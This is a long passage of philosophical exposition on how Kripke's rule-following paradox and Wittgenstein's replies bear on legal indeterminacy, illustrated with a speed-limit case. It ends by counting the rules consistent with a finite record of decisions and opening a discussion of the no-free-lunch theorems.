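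Yablon thought the paradox also leaves the lawyer's usual questions unanswered. People agree on sums and on the rule that drivers must keep to the right, but competent speakers may disagree about whether a whale is a fish, or whether Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde are one person or two. They understand the words, so a better definition of "fish" or "person" would not have prevented the dispute. For Yablon such disagreement is a brute fact, just like the agreement about addition, and Kripke's method can record it but "can go no further". Lawyers have to go on arguing, because a court must decide for one side. Their arguments sometimes change how other lawyers and judges respond to a word, as Louis Brandeis's did when he argued for a "right to privacy".

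## The reply that shared practice fixes what a rule requires

Yablon accepted Kripke's argument and denied only that it discredits the law. From 1988 onward, several legal philosophers made the more basic objection that Wittgenstein had exposed the mistake behind the paradox. They also held that his account of ordinary rule-following helps explain how legal rules can decide cases. Langille, who taught law in Toronto, published one of the earliest replies in 1988. Jes Bjarup's *Kripke's Case*, an article on how people interpret and apply rules, appeared the same year. Essays by Gene Anne Smith and Andrei Marmor appeared in a 1992 collection, *Wittgenstein and Legal Theory*. Christian Zapf and Eben Moglen followed in 1996 with *Linguistic Indeterminacy and the Rule of Law: On the Perils of Misunderstanding Wittgenstein*.

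These authors wanted different things from Wittgenstein. Langille hoped for an account of what lawyers do when they argue and decide cases, and Marmor used Wittgenstein to defend Hart. Smith was more cautious. In a passage that Arulanantham quotes, she describes the skeptics as trying to defeat every justification of the courts "at one blow". Once that attempt has failed, she writes, "the important arguments about legitimacy remain to be made".

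### Fiss, Fish and the disciplining rules

Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, had already tried to answer the skeptics in *Objectivity and Interpretation* (1982). He conceded that judges have to interpret the Constitution but denied that they may read it as they like, because "disciplining rules" constrain them. These rules specify, for example, how much weight a judge should give to a law's wording, history and likely consequences, and they supply the standards for deciding whether her reading is correct. Fiss compared them to a grammar that the legal profession shares. The people who accept these rules as binding form an interpretive community, and a judge belongs to it because of her office.

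Stanley Fish objected in *Fish v. Fiss* (1984) that a disciplining rule is itself a text, which a judge has to interpret before it can constrain her. If she needs a second rule to interpret the first, she will need a third to apply the second. Fish imagined a basketball coach who tells a novice to take only good shots, which he defines as shots taken close to the basket with no opponent in the way. In the last seconds of a game, with his team one point behind, the novice gets the ball in a crowd of defenders and holds it until the buzzer sounds, then explains that he didn't have a good shot. The coach can add an exception for the last few seconds, but sooner or later the novice will meet a situation that the amended rule doesn't cover either.

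Fish thought that an experienced player knows when to shoot because he has played the game, and that a judge with years in the profession already sees a dispute in legal terms. He therefore did not conclude that players and judges can do as they please. Langille would say something close to this, and he thought that Fish owed a good deal to Wittgenstein, whom Fish did not cite.

Langille thought Fiss was right to look for the basis of law in what judges do as a group, but wrong to accept the skeptics' premise that every legal text is open to many readings until something selects one. If that were true, a rule could not make the selection, because it would be open to many readings too.

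### The argument, applied to a speed limit

Suppose a sign on Mill Road shows a limit of 30 miles per hour, and the police record a driver at 47. The local court has fined people for nearly every speed from 31 to 70, but by chance it has never heard a case about driving at exactly 47. The driver's lawyer points out that the court's record fits a rule that forbids every speed above 30 except 47. When the prosecutor reads out the statute, which forbids driving faster than the speed on the sign, the lawyer suggests that "faster than" has always had an exception for 47.

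The lawyer can go on like this because he assumes that anyone who applies a rule must first interpret it by replacing its words or numbers with other words. On that assumption no explanation will stop him, since every explanation consists of more words that need interpreting. The first step of the reply is to notice that this regress arises only if every application of a rule needs an interpretation.

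Second, if that were so, the driver would never have finished interpreting the sign, and so could not have obeyed it. She could not have disobeyed it either, because the sign would have required nothing definite of her. But drivers obey and disobey speed limits every day, and the lawyer relies on the difference when he says his client obeyed this one. So people must sometimes grasp a rule without interpreting it, as Wittgenstein concluded in section 201.

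This argument assumes that people do follow rules. Smith defended the assumption as Wittgenstein's own. In the passage Arulanantham quotes, she holds that he was challenging a philosophical account of what it is to grasp a concept, not people's "obvious ability" to grasp one. The argument will not persuade readers who really doubt that ability, but such readers are hard to find. Langille points out that even the skeptics wrote long essays, without difficulty, in the language they considered so unstable.

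The third step in the reply is that grasping a rule without interpreting it is a technique, which people acquire by training. In Marmor's words, "learning how to follow a rule is learning to master a technique". The driver's instructor never defined "faster" for her. He told her to ease off when they came to a sign, pointed at the speedometer, and spoke up again when the needle went past 30. After some months she slowed down at such signs while talking to a passenger.

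Wittgenstein wrote in section 219 that when he obeys a rule he does not choose, but obeys it "blindly". The driver can still give reasons for what she does. If her passenger asks why she slowed down, she can point to the sign, and if he asks what the sign has to do with it, she can explain the traffic code. If he then asks why 47 counts as more than 30, she will soon run out of things to say. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker, two Oxford philosophers on whom Langille relies heavily, compared a person in this position to someone who has spent her last penny paying off her debts, and so has no money left but owes nothing.

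The driver may still have to interpret a sign now and then, since the reply is only that she doesn't have to interpret every time. For example, a branch may hide half of the sign, or the sign may set a limit of 30 "when children are present" on a street where she can see only a teenager on a bicycle.

The last step is what Wittgenstein called agreement in judgments. People who communicate by language, he wrote in section 242, must agree in their judgments as well as in their definitions. The drivers on Mill Road might all accept the same definition of a mile per hour, but they could not keep to a common limit if they read the same dial differently. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell, whom Langille quotes, used the example of measuring with a stick. Someone may know that people measure length by laying a stick end to end, and still not know that a particular object is just under fourteen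 sticks long. He cannot learn from the stick alone where to begin or what to do when the last laying goes over the edge. Unless people mostly agree about the results, they are not measuring anything. Hacker added that the world has to be fairly regular too. Weights and measures would have no use if gravity varied from hour to hour, and a color-blind person cannot fully learn "red" and "green" because he cannot use the samples that other people use to explain them.

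A speed limit can exist only if people generally agree in their judgments about which speeds exceed it. If motorists, police officers and magistrates regularly disagreed about whether 47 is more than 30, the number on the sign would not forbid any particular speed. But this agreement is not evidence against a driver charged with doing 47 in a 30 zone. The prosecutor's evidence is the radar reading, and testimony from other motorists that 47 is more than 30 would add nothing to the case.

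### Habits, purposes and clear cases

Someone might still object that the driver has merely acquired a habit. Langille credits Hart with the answer that matters most for law. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart distinguished social rules from habits, a distinction Langille traces to Wittgenstein through Peter Winch. Most people in a town may go to the cinema on Saturday nights, but nobody reproaches a neighbor who stays at home. Where there is a rule, people criticize those who break it and treat the rule as a good reason for the criticism. Hart called this the internal aspect of rules. He imagined an observer who watches a traffic light and learns to predict that cars will probably stop when it turns red. The observer's predictions may be excellent, but he has missed that the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

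Hart held that a legal system depends on a rule of this kind, which judges share and use to identify the statutes and decisions that count as law. The magistrate on Mill Road applies the statute because he and other judges treat acts of the legislature as binding, and they would criticize a judge who ignored those acts.

Marmor defends Hart's idea that a rule has clear cases. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, had denied that words alone make any case clear. He argued that a ban on vehicles in a park covers an ordinary car only because the car falls within any purpose the ban could plausibly have. Fuller liked an example from the *Philosophical Investigations* in which someone says "Show the children a game", and the listener teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice and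 excluded them when he gave the order.

He need not have thought of gambling to exclude it. Fuller took the example to show how much meaning depends on context and purpose, and Langille agrees on that point. But the example also supports Hart, because most people would know, without first considering what "game" might mean, not to teach small children to gamble. Context can matter in every case even if people don't always have to interpret it. For the same reason, the legislators who passed the speed limit did not need to think of 47 to forbid it.

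### Why the majority can be wrong

The reply differs from the view that the majority's answer is correct by definition, though the two are easily confused. On that view, saying that 47 is over the limit only means that most people would call it so. Langille rejects this view, using an example from Baker and Hacker. An adult who teaches a child the word "red" tells her that something is red, not that most people call it red, which would be a remark about people. Langille adds that majorities have often been wrong. A theory that makes them right by definition makes correctness a matter of statistics.

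Suppose that every radar gun in the county reads five miles per hour too low. For a year the police wave on drivers doing 34, and everyone who sees the readings agrees that the drivers kept to the limit. A technician then tests the guns and finds the fault. If the majority's answer were correct by definition, those drivers would have been within the limit until the technician arrived. On Langille's account, everyone had made a mistake. The technician corrected the guns by relying on a wider agreement about how to measure speed.

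But a community cannot be wrong about everything. If everyone took 47 to be less than 30, even after repeated checks with different instruments, they would probably be following some other rule, or none, rather than misapplying the limit. So agreement does not make any single verdict correct, but it restricts how wrong a whole community can be, and to that extent the two views are closer than Langille suggests.

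Philosophers who accept most of the reply also disagree about whether the practice must involve more than one person. Baker and Hacker thought that a castaway could follow rules of his own if he behaved regularly enough and corrected himself. Norman Malcolm argued in 1989 that Wittgenstein's account applies only where a community agrees. The question is important to the argument against private language, but it hardly matters for traffic law, since legislatures set speed limits for other people to follow.

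Langille argued that people can criticize a practice even if it fixes what legal rules require, because critics depend on the practice themselves. Allan Hutchinson and Andrew Petter had described Canada's constitutional Charter of Rights and Freedoms as resting on nothing. But Langille found them convincing when they complained that the courts protected the speech of advertisers and wealthy campaign donors but sided with property owners against speakers, because every lawyer recognizes such inconsistency as a fault. Judith Fudge had concluded that the courts would not use the Charter in ways that threatened the economic and political order. Langille replied that even a correct prediction of this kind is not yet a criticism, because it leaves open whether the courts *should* decide otherwise.

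This shows that a critic needs some standards that her readers share, but they need not be the legal profession's. A critic who thinks lawyers respect property too much can appeal to moral views that people hold outside the courts.

### What Kripke did not claim

Langille attributes the majority view to Kripke. He writes that on Kripke's account the community looks over the competing interpretations of a rule and "chooses a winner". He also says Kripke believed that following even the simplest rule is impossible. Kripke held neither view, and he framed his skeptical solution to avoid both.

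Arulanantham reports that every legal scholar he had encountered, including Langille and Smith, made the same error of taking Kripke to endorse skepticism. He reads Kripke as holding that a community's agreement determines what its members are warranted in saying, and as taking no position on whether it also determines what is true. Because the magistrate's judgments about speed agree with other people's, he is entitled to say that the driver broke the limit, but it does not follow that this agreement makes her guilty.

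Kripke also gave a central place to the remarks on agreement that his critics cite against him. He thought it a brute fact that people who learn from the same few sums give the same answers to new ones, and that without it people could not sustain the practice of saying who can add. He and Langille therefore agree that there would be no rules without agreement in judgments. But Langille thinks the trained driver has grasped a rule that forbids 47, while Kripke conceded that no fact determines that she grasped that rule rather than the lawyer's.

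Langille is no fairer to Yablon, whom he accuses of celebrating Kripke's skepticism, although Yablon thought it did the law no harm.

### A practice is finite too

The most serious objection to the reply is that a practice is finite, just as a person's past is. The court on Mill Road has decided a limited number of cases, and the county's driving instructors have given a limited number of lessons and corrections. Everything anyone has done there fits both the rule that forbids all speeds above 30 and the lawyer's rule. Calling the driver's ability a technique does not help, because the lawyer can ask which technique it is. Perhaps the driver has mastered the technique of slowing down to 30 unless she is doing 47. People's past agreement does not settle cases that nobody has judged yet, and the objections that Kripke raised against Jones's dispositions also apply to people's dispositions to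 agree about those cases.

John McDowell had addressed this problem in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), where he described two dangers that he called Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla is the regress that results from treating all understanding as interpretation. A philosopher can avoid it by holding that people at bottom simply react as their training has disposed them to. But if there is nothing beneath the practice except reactions, no reaction is right or wrong, and so there is no rule. This is Charybdis, and McDowell thought that Kripke's solution and a related account by the British philosopher Crispin Wright both fell into it.

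McDowell used Wittgenstein's idea of a custom to find a way between the two. The driver who brakes at the sign without thinking is still following a rule, because her braking belongs to a custom of going by such signs. The lawyer complains that the custom is finite. McDowell would reply that the lawyer is describing it from the outside, as a series of sounds and movements, and that under this description it fits many rules. People who take part in the custom do not encounter it that way. When the instructor says "It's thirty here", his pupil hears what he means without having to work it out from his past behavior. McDowell wrote that "a capacity for a meeting of minds", rather than a match in outward behavior, holds a linguistic community together. The pupil has learned that the limit is 30, which forbids 47 whether or not anyone has ever driven at that speed.

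A skeptic will ask how the pupil came to understand the same rule as her instructor rather than the lawyer's rule. McDowell thought it a mistake to demand an answer that mentions no meanings or rules, because doing so tries to dig below what Wittgenstein called bedrock. His position partly resembles the view that meaning is a state of its own kind, which Kripke dismissed as mysterious, but McDowell ties understanding to a shared custom. If he is right, a record of behavior can fit many rules because it leaves out what settles which one people are following. But McDowell does not explain in simpler terms what settles this, so his answer will satisfy only readers who doubt that such an explanation is needed.

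The legal authors say much less about the objection. Langille grants that precedent always underdetermines how people should go on, but calls this unimportant. He writes that there is "no gap to be filled" between a rule and its application. He cites Baker and Hacker, who held that a rule and its extension are internally related. A rule that allowed people to drive at 47 would not be a limit of 30, just as a function that gave 5 for 68 and 57 would not be addition. This is correct, but the skeptic never disputed it. The lawyer can agree that a limit of 30 forbids 47 and still ask what makes the sign on Mill Road express that limit.

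Langille also argues that where no further justification is possible, genuine doubt is not possible either. This resembles McDowell's refusal to dig below bedrock, but McDowell tries to explain how a blind reaction can be correct, and Langille does not. Marmor comes nearer to an explanation when he writes that a rule is connected to actions by the existence of a custom of using a sign "thus and so, and not otherwise". But the skeptic asks how a finite custom can exclude "otherwise" in cases that have not come up, and to answer that, Marmor needs something like McDowell's account. According to Arulanantham, Smith and Marmor both treat the stability of meaning as a premise of Wittgenstein's argument. Starting from that premise avoids the objection without refuting it.

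Even so, the reply can succeed against the legal skeptics, who claimed that a judge's politics must decide the case because the rule leaves her with a choice. The magistrate who fines the driver for doing 47 has made no such choice. He learned to apply the limit as everyone else did, and the lawyer's alternative never occurred to him. Kripke could accept this description, because he also thought that people answer new sums without hesitation and without choosing among interpretations. So whichever of Kripke and McDowell is right about the facts, the claim that every legal decision is a political choice fails in cases as plain as this one, because people agree on how to apply a speed limit. Judges often have no comparable agreement in the disputes that reach the higher courts.

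## Whether shared practice is enough for courts

A magistrate who fines a driver for doing 47 in a 30 zone can rely on a practice everyone shares. But suppose the driver was rushing a bleeding passenger to the hospital, and the statute mentions no exception for emergencies. Some judges would read one into it and others would convict her, although all of them would agree that she exceeded the limit. From 1990 onward, legal philosophers argued about whether Wittgenstein's account of rule-following helps in a case like this.

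### Examples on which everyone agrees

Brian Bix (1990), in *The Application (and Mis-Application) of Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations to Legal Theory*, thought that lawyers on both sides had expected too much of Wittgenstein. By a "rule" Wittgenstein meant any standard that covers an indefinite range of cases and by which people call actions correct or incorrect, which is much broader than what lawyers mean by the word. According to Bix, Wittgenstein deliberately chose examples in which people would agree on the right answer, such as understanding a signpost or continuing a simple series. He wanted to know what about the rule, or the people who follow it, makes that answer right.

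If Bix is correct, Tushnet could not use the series example to show that constitutional cases are open, because almost everyone continues the series the same way. Langille could not use it to show that such cases are closed either. He had written of "the grammar of judicial review" and "the grammar of constitutional adjudication". Bix objected that Wittgenstein used "grammar" when discussing words and concepts, and that applying the term to social practices is misleading. The grammar of "faster" may settle that 47 is faster than 30, but that doesn't mean anything similar settles whether an emergency excuses the driver.

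Bix's observation is a fair warning about contested cases, but it has less force against Kripke's version of the argument, which Kripke meant to extend from addition to every other rule. The observation therefore limits where Wittgenstein's answer applies more than it limits where the paradox applies.

### The critique without the cure

Arulanantham built his thesis on this difference. He agreed with Langille that Wittgenstein did not think language indeterminate, but he separated Wittgenstein's criticism of rules from his account of how people manage without the support that rules were supposed to give. The criticism applies to any practice in which rules are meant to make answers correct, so it applies to the statute on wills as much as to addition. Wittgenstein's account of training and agreement depends on features of simple arithmetic and everyday speech that courts lack, so Arulanantham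 concluded that it does not carry over to law. He was not interested in a theory that would explain only how people obey stop signs, because he was concerned with how courts interpret statutes and constitutions.

One of Arulanantham's reasons concerns disagreement. The philosopher Simon Blackburn had pointed out that if misapplying a rule means departing from how everyone else applies it, nobody can misapply a rule where people have no common way of applying it. Legal systems expect disagreement and provide appeals and other procedures to deal with it. Even agreement among judges can mislead, because three judges who sign one opinion after discussing the case have not shown that each would have reached the same result alone. Arulanantham calls such agreement collusive, unlike the agreement of people who add up the same figures separately.

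He did not want his argument to depend on how much people disagree, and he criticized Bix for dividing cases into easy and hard ones. Some problems in mathematics are very hard, and a lawyer can often predict the result of a case at once. Law looks more prone to disagreement than mathematics if one compares the constitutional right to privacy with addition, but not if one compares a speed limit with Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians long failed to prove. The ease of a case also concerns how people come to know the answer, whereas Kripke's skeptic asks what makes it the answer.

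Arulanantham put more weight on Wittgenstein's view that correctness differs from one activity to another. A person can be as certain that a friend is depressed as that 25 × 25 = 625, but these are different kinds of certainty. Arulanantham argued that law differs from other activities because people demand reasons. Wittgenstein wrote that if someone he feared ordered him to continue a series, he would do so at once, untroubled by the lack of reasons. When a teacher's reasons run out, he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." A judge who convicts the driver cannot end her opinion that way, because the state will use force to carry out her decision. If she says that this is how "we" apply the statute, but the judge in the next courtroom applies it differently, the driver may well ask whose practice she means.

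He then set out what a theory of correct legal decisions would have to do. It would have to fit the particular features of law. For example, people can sensibly say that the Supreme Court got a legal question wrong, even though it has the last word on most of them. The theory would also have to explain what takes a judge from the words of a rule to a decision, without citing further rules, because that would restart the regress of interpretations. And whatever takes her to the decision must be able to justify her power over the people in front of her.

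Arulanantham thought the best-known theories fail this test. Neutral principles are rules for applying rules, so they do not stop the regress. Theories of legal culture, such as Fiss's interpretive community, have a better chance, since a judge may absorb a sense of how cases should come out without learning it as a rule. But he saw no reason to think the public would choose to live under a culture that had grown up among judges. He accepted that someone might find a better theory, and concluded that the skeptics "may be wrong, but they remain to be answered".

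### Which of these reasons succeed

The argument from disagreement succeeds in the case of the bleeding passenger. The judges' shared training has not led them to the same answer, so they cannot truthfully appeal to how everyone applies the statute. Arulanantham is also right that Marmor went straight from arithmetic to law without asking whether the two differ. But the argument from disagreement gives no reason to doubt the shared practice where judges agree, as they do about the ordinary speeding driver.

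Arulanantham's claim that ideology can move a judge without interpretation, while a legal rule cannot, is weaker, because he allows in his remarks on legal culture that a judge's training may be what takes her from the words of a rule to a decision. If so, part of the solution to the paradox does carry over to law, and his remaining objection is that her training does not justify her power.

Judges owe people reasons, mainly where people disagree and shared practice does not already settle the matter. An ordinary speeding driver has no real complaint if the magistrate cannot explain why 47 is more than 30. But a driver who sped in an emergency wants to know why saving a life does not excuse her, and the judge can say a good deal about the danger to pedestrians or how the legislature treats ambulances.

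The force of Arulanantham's objection to a culture of judges also depends on which words are at issue. Voters, legislators, drivers and judges all learned "faster" and "thirty" in much the same way. A judge who applies these words as everyone does is applying a rule that voters could understand when they chose the people who made it, rather than imposing her profession's habits on outsiders. The objection has more force when a case depends on a term or a style of argument that only lawyers know, because the public had little part in forming it.

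### Predictable decisions and legitimate ones

Arulanantham is most convincing when he distinguishes the predictability of decisions from their legitimacy. He describes an observer who knows that a court is very conservative and correctly predicts how it will decide a gay rights case, while knowing nothing about equal protection or privacy law. Her success does not show that legal rules determined the outcome. Similarly, everyone knows that no judge will order a jaywalker's execution, but a skeptic can attribute this to judges' moral views. Easy predictions are therefore not enough to refute the skeptics.

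Predictability is still valuable. Someone who wants to stay out of prison needs a reliable forecast of what courts will punish, whatever makes it reliable. Legitimacy requires more than predictability. Arulanantham considers theories on which a government is legitimate because people consent to it, because they would consent in ideal conditions, or because it follows natural law. On all of these theories, legitimate power rests on principles that judges must be able to act on. Electing judges would give the losing party some influence over a court that decides by ideology, but Arulanantham doubts it would secure the consistency that fairness also requires.

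His distinction adds to Yablon's idea of causal indeterminacy, because a rule may lead every judge to the same answer, and so be causally determinate, only because the judges share the same politics. We can test for this by asking what would happen if the legislature changed the rule. If it raised the limit on Mill Road to 50, magistrates would stop convicting people for driving at 47. The conservative court, however, might reach the same result in the gay rights case whatever the statutes said. When decisions change with the statute, voters can affect them by electing different legislators, which a theory based on consent requires. Kripke's skeptic can accept all this, since it concerns how judges respond to legislation, not what fact gives the legislation its meaning.

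### D'Amato's argument, premise by premise

In *Pragmatic Indeterminacy* (1990), the American law professor Anthony D'Amato held that the law never requires any particular outcome, a bolder claim than Arulanantham's. Pannier's *D'Amato, Kripke, and Legal Indeterminacy* (2000) illustrates what this would mean with a prisoner who asks his executioner whether the law requires his death. If D'Amato is right, the executioner should answer that the law never requires anything and that the execution is an arbitrary result of the legal process.

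D'Amato calls any view that denies his claim "formalism". In Pannier's reconstruction, the part of his case that relies on Kripke comes to this:

1. Either formalism is true or the law is radically indeterminate.
2. If formalism is true, words have core meanings that nobody can reasonably dispute.
3. No amount of past use of a word justifies applying it in any particular way now.
4. If past use cannot justify a present application, words have no such core meanings.
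5. So formalism is false, and the law is radically indeterminate.

Pannier grants step 1, which is true by definition. He also grants step 2, once he has weakened it to say that at least some words have clear instances, and he accepts step 4. That leaves step 3, for which D'Amato offers only a short summary of Kripke. In the summary, a woman who has never added 68 and 57 may give any answer, such as 2,381, and say that she was using "quaddition". (This is one of six arguments D'Amato gives against core meanings, and Pannier leaves the other five for another occasion.)

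Because neither D'Amato nor Kripke had set out the skeptic's argument formally, Pannier did so in twenty-five steps. The skeptic first supposes, in order to refute it, that people can use language. If they can, a speaker has tied a word to a rule on certain past occasions, and each of those occasions gives her a reason to apply the word in the same way today. But she can now reinterpret each occasion as one on which she tied the word to a different rule, which agrees with the first in all past cases but differs from it today. If so, the skeptic argues, none of the occasions gives her a reason to say one thing rather than another. This contradicts the earlier claim that each of them does, so the skeptic concludes that using language is impossible.

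Pannier's version of the argument does not assume that a person's past use of a word is finite. He counts at least ten places where Kripke mentions this assumption, but Kripke says in a footnote that the argument can do without it. Suppose Jones had thought of every possible sum and had told himself to answer "125" to the one in question. The skeptic could still ask what Jones meant by that instruction. A legislature therefore could not escape the paradox even by listing every future case in its statute.

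Pannier accepts that the speaker can reinterpret her past but denies that she loses her reasons by doing so. He imagines a woman who has often looked at her left hand and called it a "human hand". The skeptic suggests that she used the phrase for human hands except in her own living room at 10:30 a.m. on March 17, 1998, when it applied only to any giraffe present. Pannier replies that the skeptic can give this meaning to the words she uses to describe her past, but that she remembers more than words. She remembers recognizing a hand and judging that she could use the same phrase for anything essentially similar. She could say that she had followed the giraffe rule, but that would not make it true. Pannier adds that the skeptic must use "giraffe" and "living room" in their ordinary senses even to state the rival rule.

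Pannier is right that nobody changes a past act by redescribing it. But Kripke's skeptic wants to know what fact made the act a case of following the ordinary rule, and he takes that fact for granted. The woman's judgment about what is "essentially similar" does not supply it, since the pupil who wrote 1004 also thought he was continuing in the same way. The skeptic also does not contradict herself by using ordinary words, because on Pannier's own reconstruction she assumes that language works in order to derive a contradiction from that assumption.

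D'Amato's argument is easier to resist at step 4, which Pannier accepts. On Kripke's skeptical solution, no fact about the past justifies answering 125, yet people who know how to add would not consider 2,381 a reasonable answer. "Plus" would then have a core meaning that nobody can reasonably dispute, even if step 3 were true. D'Amato could reply that a dispute is unreasonable only if some fact about past use settles it. But a formalist need not believe in core meanings that depend on such facts, so step 2 would fail instead.

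According to Pannier, D'Amato held that moral intuitions can make legal outcomes determinate, and that the paradox does not affect these intuitions because they are essentially nonlinguistic. But Kripke's objection to feelings and mental images seems to apply equally to a judge's feeling that an outcome is just.

### Real kinds

Pannier's reply to the skeptic relies on the belief that properties such as being a human hand exist independently of minds and languages, and that words ultimately get their meanings from those properties. He does not defend this belief in his article, but he cites the legal philosopher Michael Moore's criticism of the opposite view that human conventions fix what words mean. Moore holds that legal words refer to real kinds of things, and that the nature of the kind, rather than people's practice, determines what the word applies to.

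Suppose a statute allows surgeons to take organs only from patients who are dead. On a realist view, "dead" refers to a real condition that a patient is either in or not, whatever doctors and judges believe. If researchers discovered that some patients whom everyone had counted as dead could recover, the whole community would have been wrong about them. Langille could allow for such mistakes only within limits, because he thought correctness depends on a background of agreement. Realism also explains how a statute can cover a patient in a state that no legislator imagined.

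A skeptic can accept that real kinds exist and still ask which of them a word refers to. Every patient correctly called "dead" so far belongs to the kind the realist has in mind, but also to a strange kind that includes all the dead until next Tuesday and all the sleeping after that. The nature of death cannot show which of these kinds "dead" refers to. Kripke made the same objection to Frege's timeless senses.

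The realist may answer that some ways of grouping things follow real divisions in nature, and that words refer to such groups unless people decide otherwise. This answer is better than an appeal to dispositions because it relies on something outside the speaker's finite record. The skeptic will ask why a speaker's words should follow those divisions, but the realist at least has a principled reason to reject the strange kind.

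The answer works less well for much of the law's own vocabulary. Death may have a nature that researchers can investigate, but "resident" and "taxable income" apply to whatever legislators and courts have decided. Identifying a legal institution's function, which a realist might offer in place of a hidden structure, would not always settle a case either (the essay by Moore that Pannier cites is called *Law as a Functional Kind*). The judges in the emergency case could agree that speed limits exist to save lives and still disagree about whether that purpose excuses the driver.

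### Whether the paradox matters to law

Other philosophers thought that lawyers could have ignored the paradox. Oliveira (2018), in *La aplicación de la “paradoja escéptica” al derecho*, describes two arguments for this view and rejects both. He illustrates the paradox with a tax case adapted from the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz. A statute requires citizens to pay 10% of their income. Héctor, who has earned $1,000,000, offers $50,000 and says that "%" in the statute stands for *torcentaje*, which is the same as a percentage for incomes below $1,000,000 but is $50,000 for all others. The tax office cannot refute him by pointing to a fact about what the legislators had in mind.

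Michael Steven Green, in *Dworkin's Fallacy, or What the Philosophy of Language Can't Teach Us about the Law* (2003), warned against confusing a practice with the practice of describing it. As Oliveira explains the argument, Kripke's paradox threatens a philosophical description of rule-following, and people can go on following rules even if that description is unsound. Matthew Kramer took a similar view. Jules Coleman and Brian Leiter had argued in 1993 that even if the paradox succeeded, people would still believe they can tell what a rule means, and the only doubt would be about where that knowledge comes from.

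In *Wittgenstein on Rules: The Phantom Menace* (2002), Hershovitz argued that Wittgenstein's remarks on rule-following do not concern what judges do in court, because Wittgenstein was writing about unreflective rule-following. Hershovitz held that, at the most basic level, people use words without reasons, in whatever way comes naturally after their training, whereas judges give reasons for applying a rule as they do and wonder whether they have applied it correctly. Bix had drawn the same contrast between language and law in a 1993 book.

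Green is right about legal practice. The tax office will demand $100,000 from Héctor whatever philosophers conclude about meaning. But Oliveira replies that the paradox still matters to philosophers who explain law as a system of rules. Hart, for instance, argued that in a society with only simple rules of obligation, people are uncertain what the rules are, and that further rules for identifying, changing and applying them can remedy this. The remedy works only if those further rules can themselves settle questions. A theorist who says that Héctor owes the money *because* the rule requires it must likewise explain what it is for a rule to require anything.

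Oliveira also argues that people who accept the paradox about language cannot exempt the law, because legislatures and courts state most legal rules in words. If words meant nothing, the argument for exempting the law would mean nothing either. This is a good reply to someone who believes the paradox destroys meaning, but it does not answer Coleman and Leiter, who thought people would still understand rules even if the paradox succeeded.

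Oliveira rejects Hershovitz's claim that language is unreflective, since people often give reasons for using a word as they do. His more important reply is that law depends on language in any case. The members of a court can discuss whether a flat tax is fair to Héctor only if they already agree on what 10% of a million is, and they apply such words and numbers without reflection.

The same reply helps answer Arulanantham's thesis. He and Hershovitz contrasted thoughtful judges with people who apply words automatically. Hershovitz inferred that the paradox does not affect courts, while Arulanantham inferred that it does and that Wittgenstein's answer to it fails there. But judges have to use ordinary words to give reasons, so a doubt about those words affects their reasoning too. If training and agreement are enough to answer the doubt in everyday speech, they also answer it for the ordinary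 words in a judge's opinion.

Oliveira recommends that legal philosophers accept both the paradox and Kripke's skeptical solution. One obstacle he considers is Margaret Radin's 1989 view that agreement in action is the primary mark of a rule, which implies that there is no legal rule wherever lawyers disagree. Oliveira answers that such disagreements occur mostly in the appeal courts, while lower courts resolve the great majority of disputes under rules that nobody contests. He also denies that agreement is the test of a correct answer. A practice needs broad agreement to be of any use, but a dissenting judge still belongs to it as long as others can see her as following the usual procedures for applying rules and settling disputes.

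This is a sensible way to describe the two judges who disagree about the bleeding passenger. Both belong to the same practice, and neither has misunderstood the speed limit in the way the pupil misunderstood "+2". Oliveira admits that his account does not yet explain what role law plays in people's lives, which he thinks the reasons for a particular answer depend on. If law exists mainly to let people rely on one another's behavior, the judge who convicts has a point, since other road users expect drivers to keep to the limit. The judge who acquits may reply that hardly anyone expects a driver to let her passenger die.

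## How many rules fit a finite record: from precedent to training data

The two judges who disagree about the bleeding passenger are working from the same earlier decisions. If the legal system is small enough, we can count exactly how many rules fit those decisions.

### Counting the rules

Suppose the court on Mill Road records four facts about each driver: whether she exceeded the limit, whether she was driving in an emergency, whether it was dark and whether the road was wet. Each answer is yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible kinds of case. A rule assigns a verdict of guilty or not guilty to each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Most of them are absurd, such as the rule that only drivers who stay within the limit on wet nights are guilty.

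By now the court has decided 12 of the 16 kinds. It has acquitted everyone who kept to the limit (eight kinds) and convicted everyone who exceeded it without an emergency (four kinds). It has never heard a case of someone exceeding the limit in an emergency. A rule that fits the record must match the court's verdicts on the 12 decided kinds, but it can have either verdict for each of the other four. So 2⁴ = 16 rules still fit the record, and the other 65,520 do not.

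The driver with the bleeding passenger, who sped on a dry afternoon, now comes to court. Eight of the 16 remaining rules require a conviction and eight require an acquittal. If the court acquits her, eight rules remain, and they split four to four on the same emergency at night. Each new decision halves the number of rules, but those that remain still split evenly on every undecided case. When only one kind of case is left undecided, two rules still fit the record, and they give opposite verdicts on that case.

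In general, n yes-or-no features give N = 2ⁿ kinds of case and 2ᴺ rules. If a record covers m different kinds, then k = N − m kinds remain undecided and 2ᵏ rules fit. For each undecided kind, half of those rules give yes and half give no. Real disputes have far more than four features. With 20 there are 1,048,576 kinds of case, and a court that had decided a million of them would leave 48,576 open, so the number of rules that fit its record would have 14,623 digits.

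Morris Cohen's remark that one case falls under any number of rules is therefore an understatement, since many rules can also fit a long record. The count also makes the court's problem look smaller than it is, because it assumes a fixed list of features. Suppose the court has heard just one case of each of the 12 kinds, and a lawyer asks whether each took place on a Tuesday. This new feature doubles the kinds of case from 16 to 32. The same 12 decisions now leave 20 kinds open, and the number of fitting rules rises from 16 to 1,048,576. Kripke's skeptic did much the same to Jones when she asked whether either number was 57 or more, a feature that nobody had thought worth recording.

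### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

A learner here is any method that takes decided cases and returns answers for undecided ones. Suppose one learner predicts a conviction in all four emergency cases. Of the 16 rules that fit the record, one agrees with it on all four cases, four agree on three, six on two, four on one, and one on none. On average across the 16 rules, the learner gets two of the four cases right, which is no better than tossing a coin. The counts are the same for any other set of four predictions.

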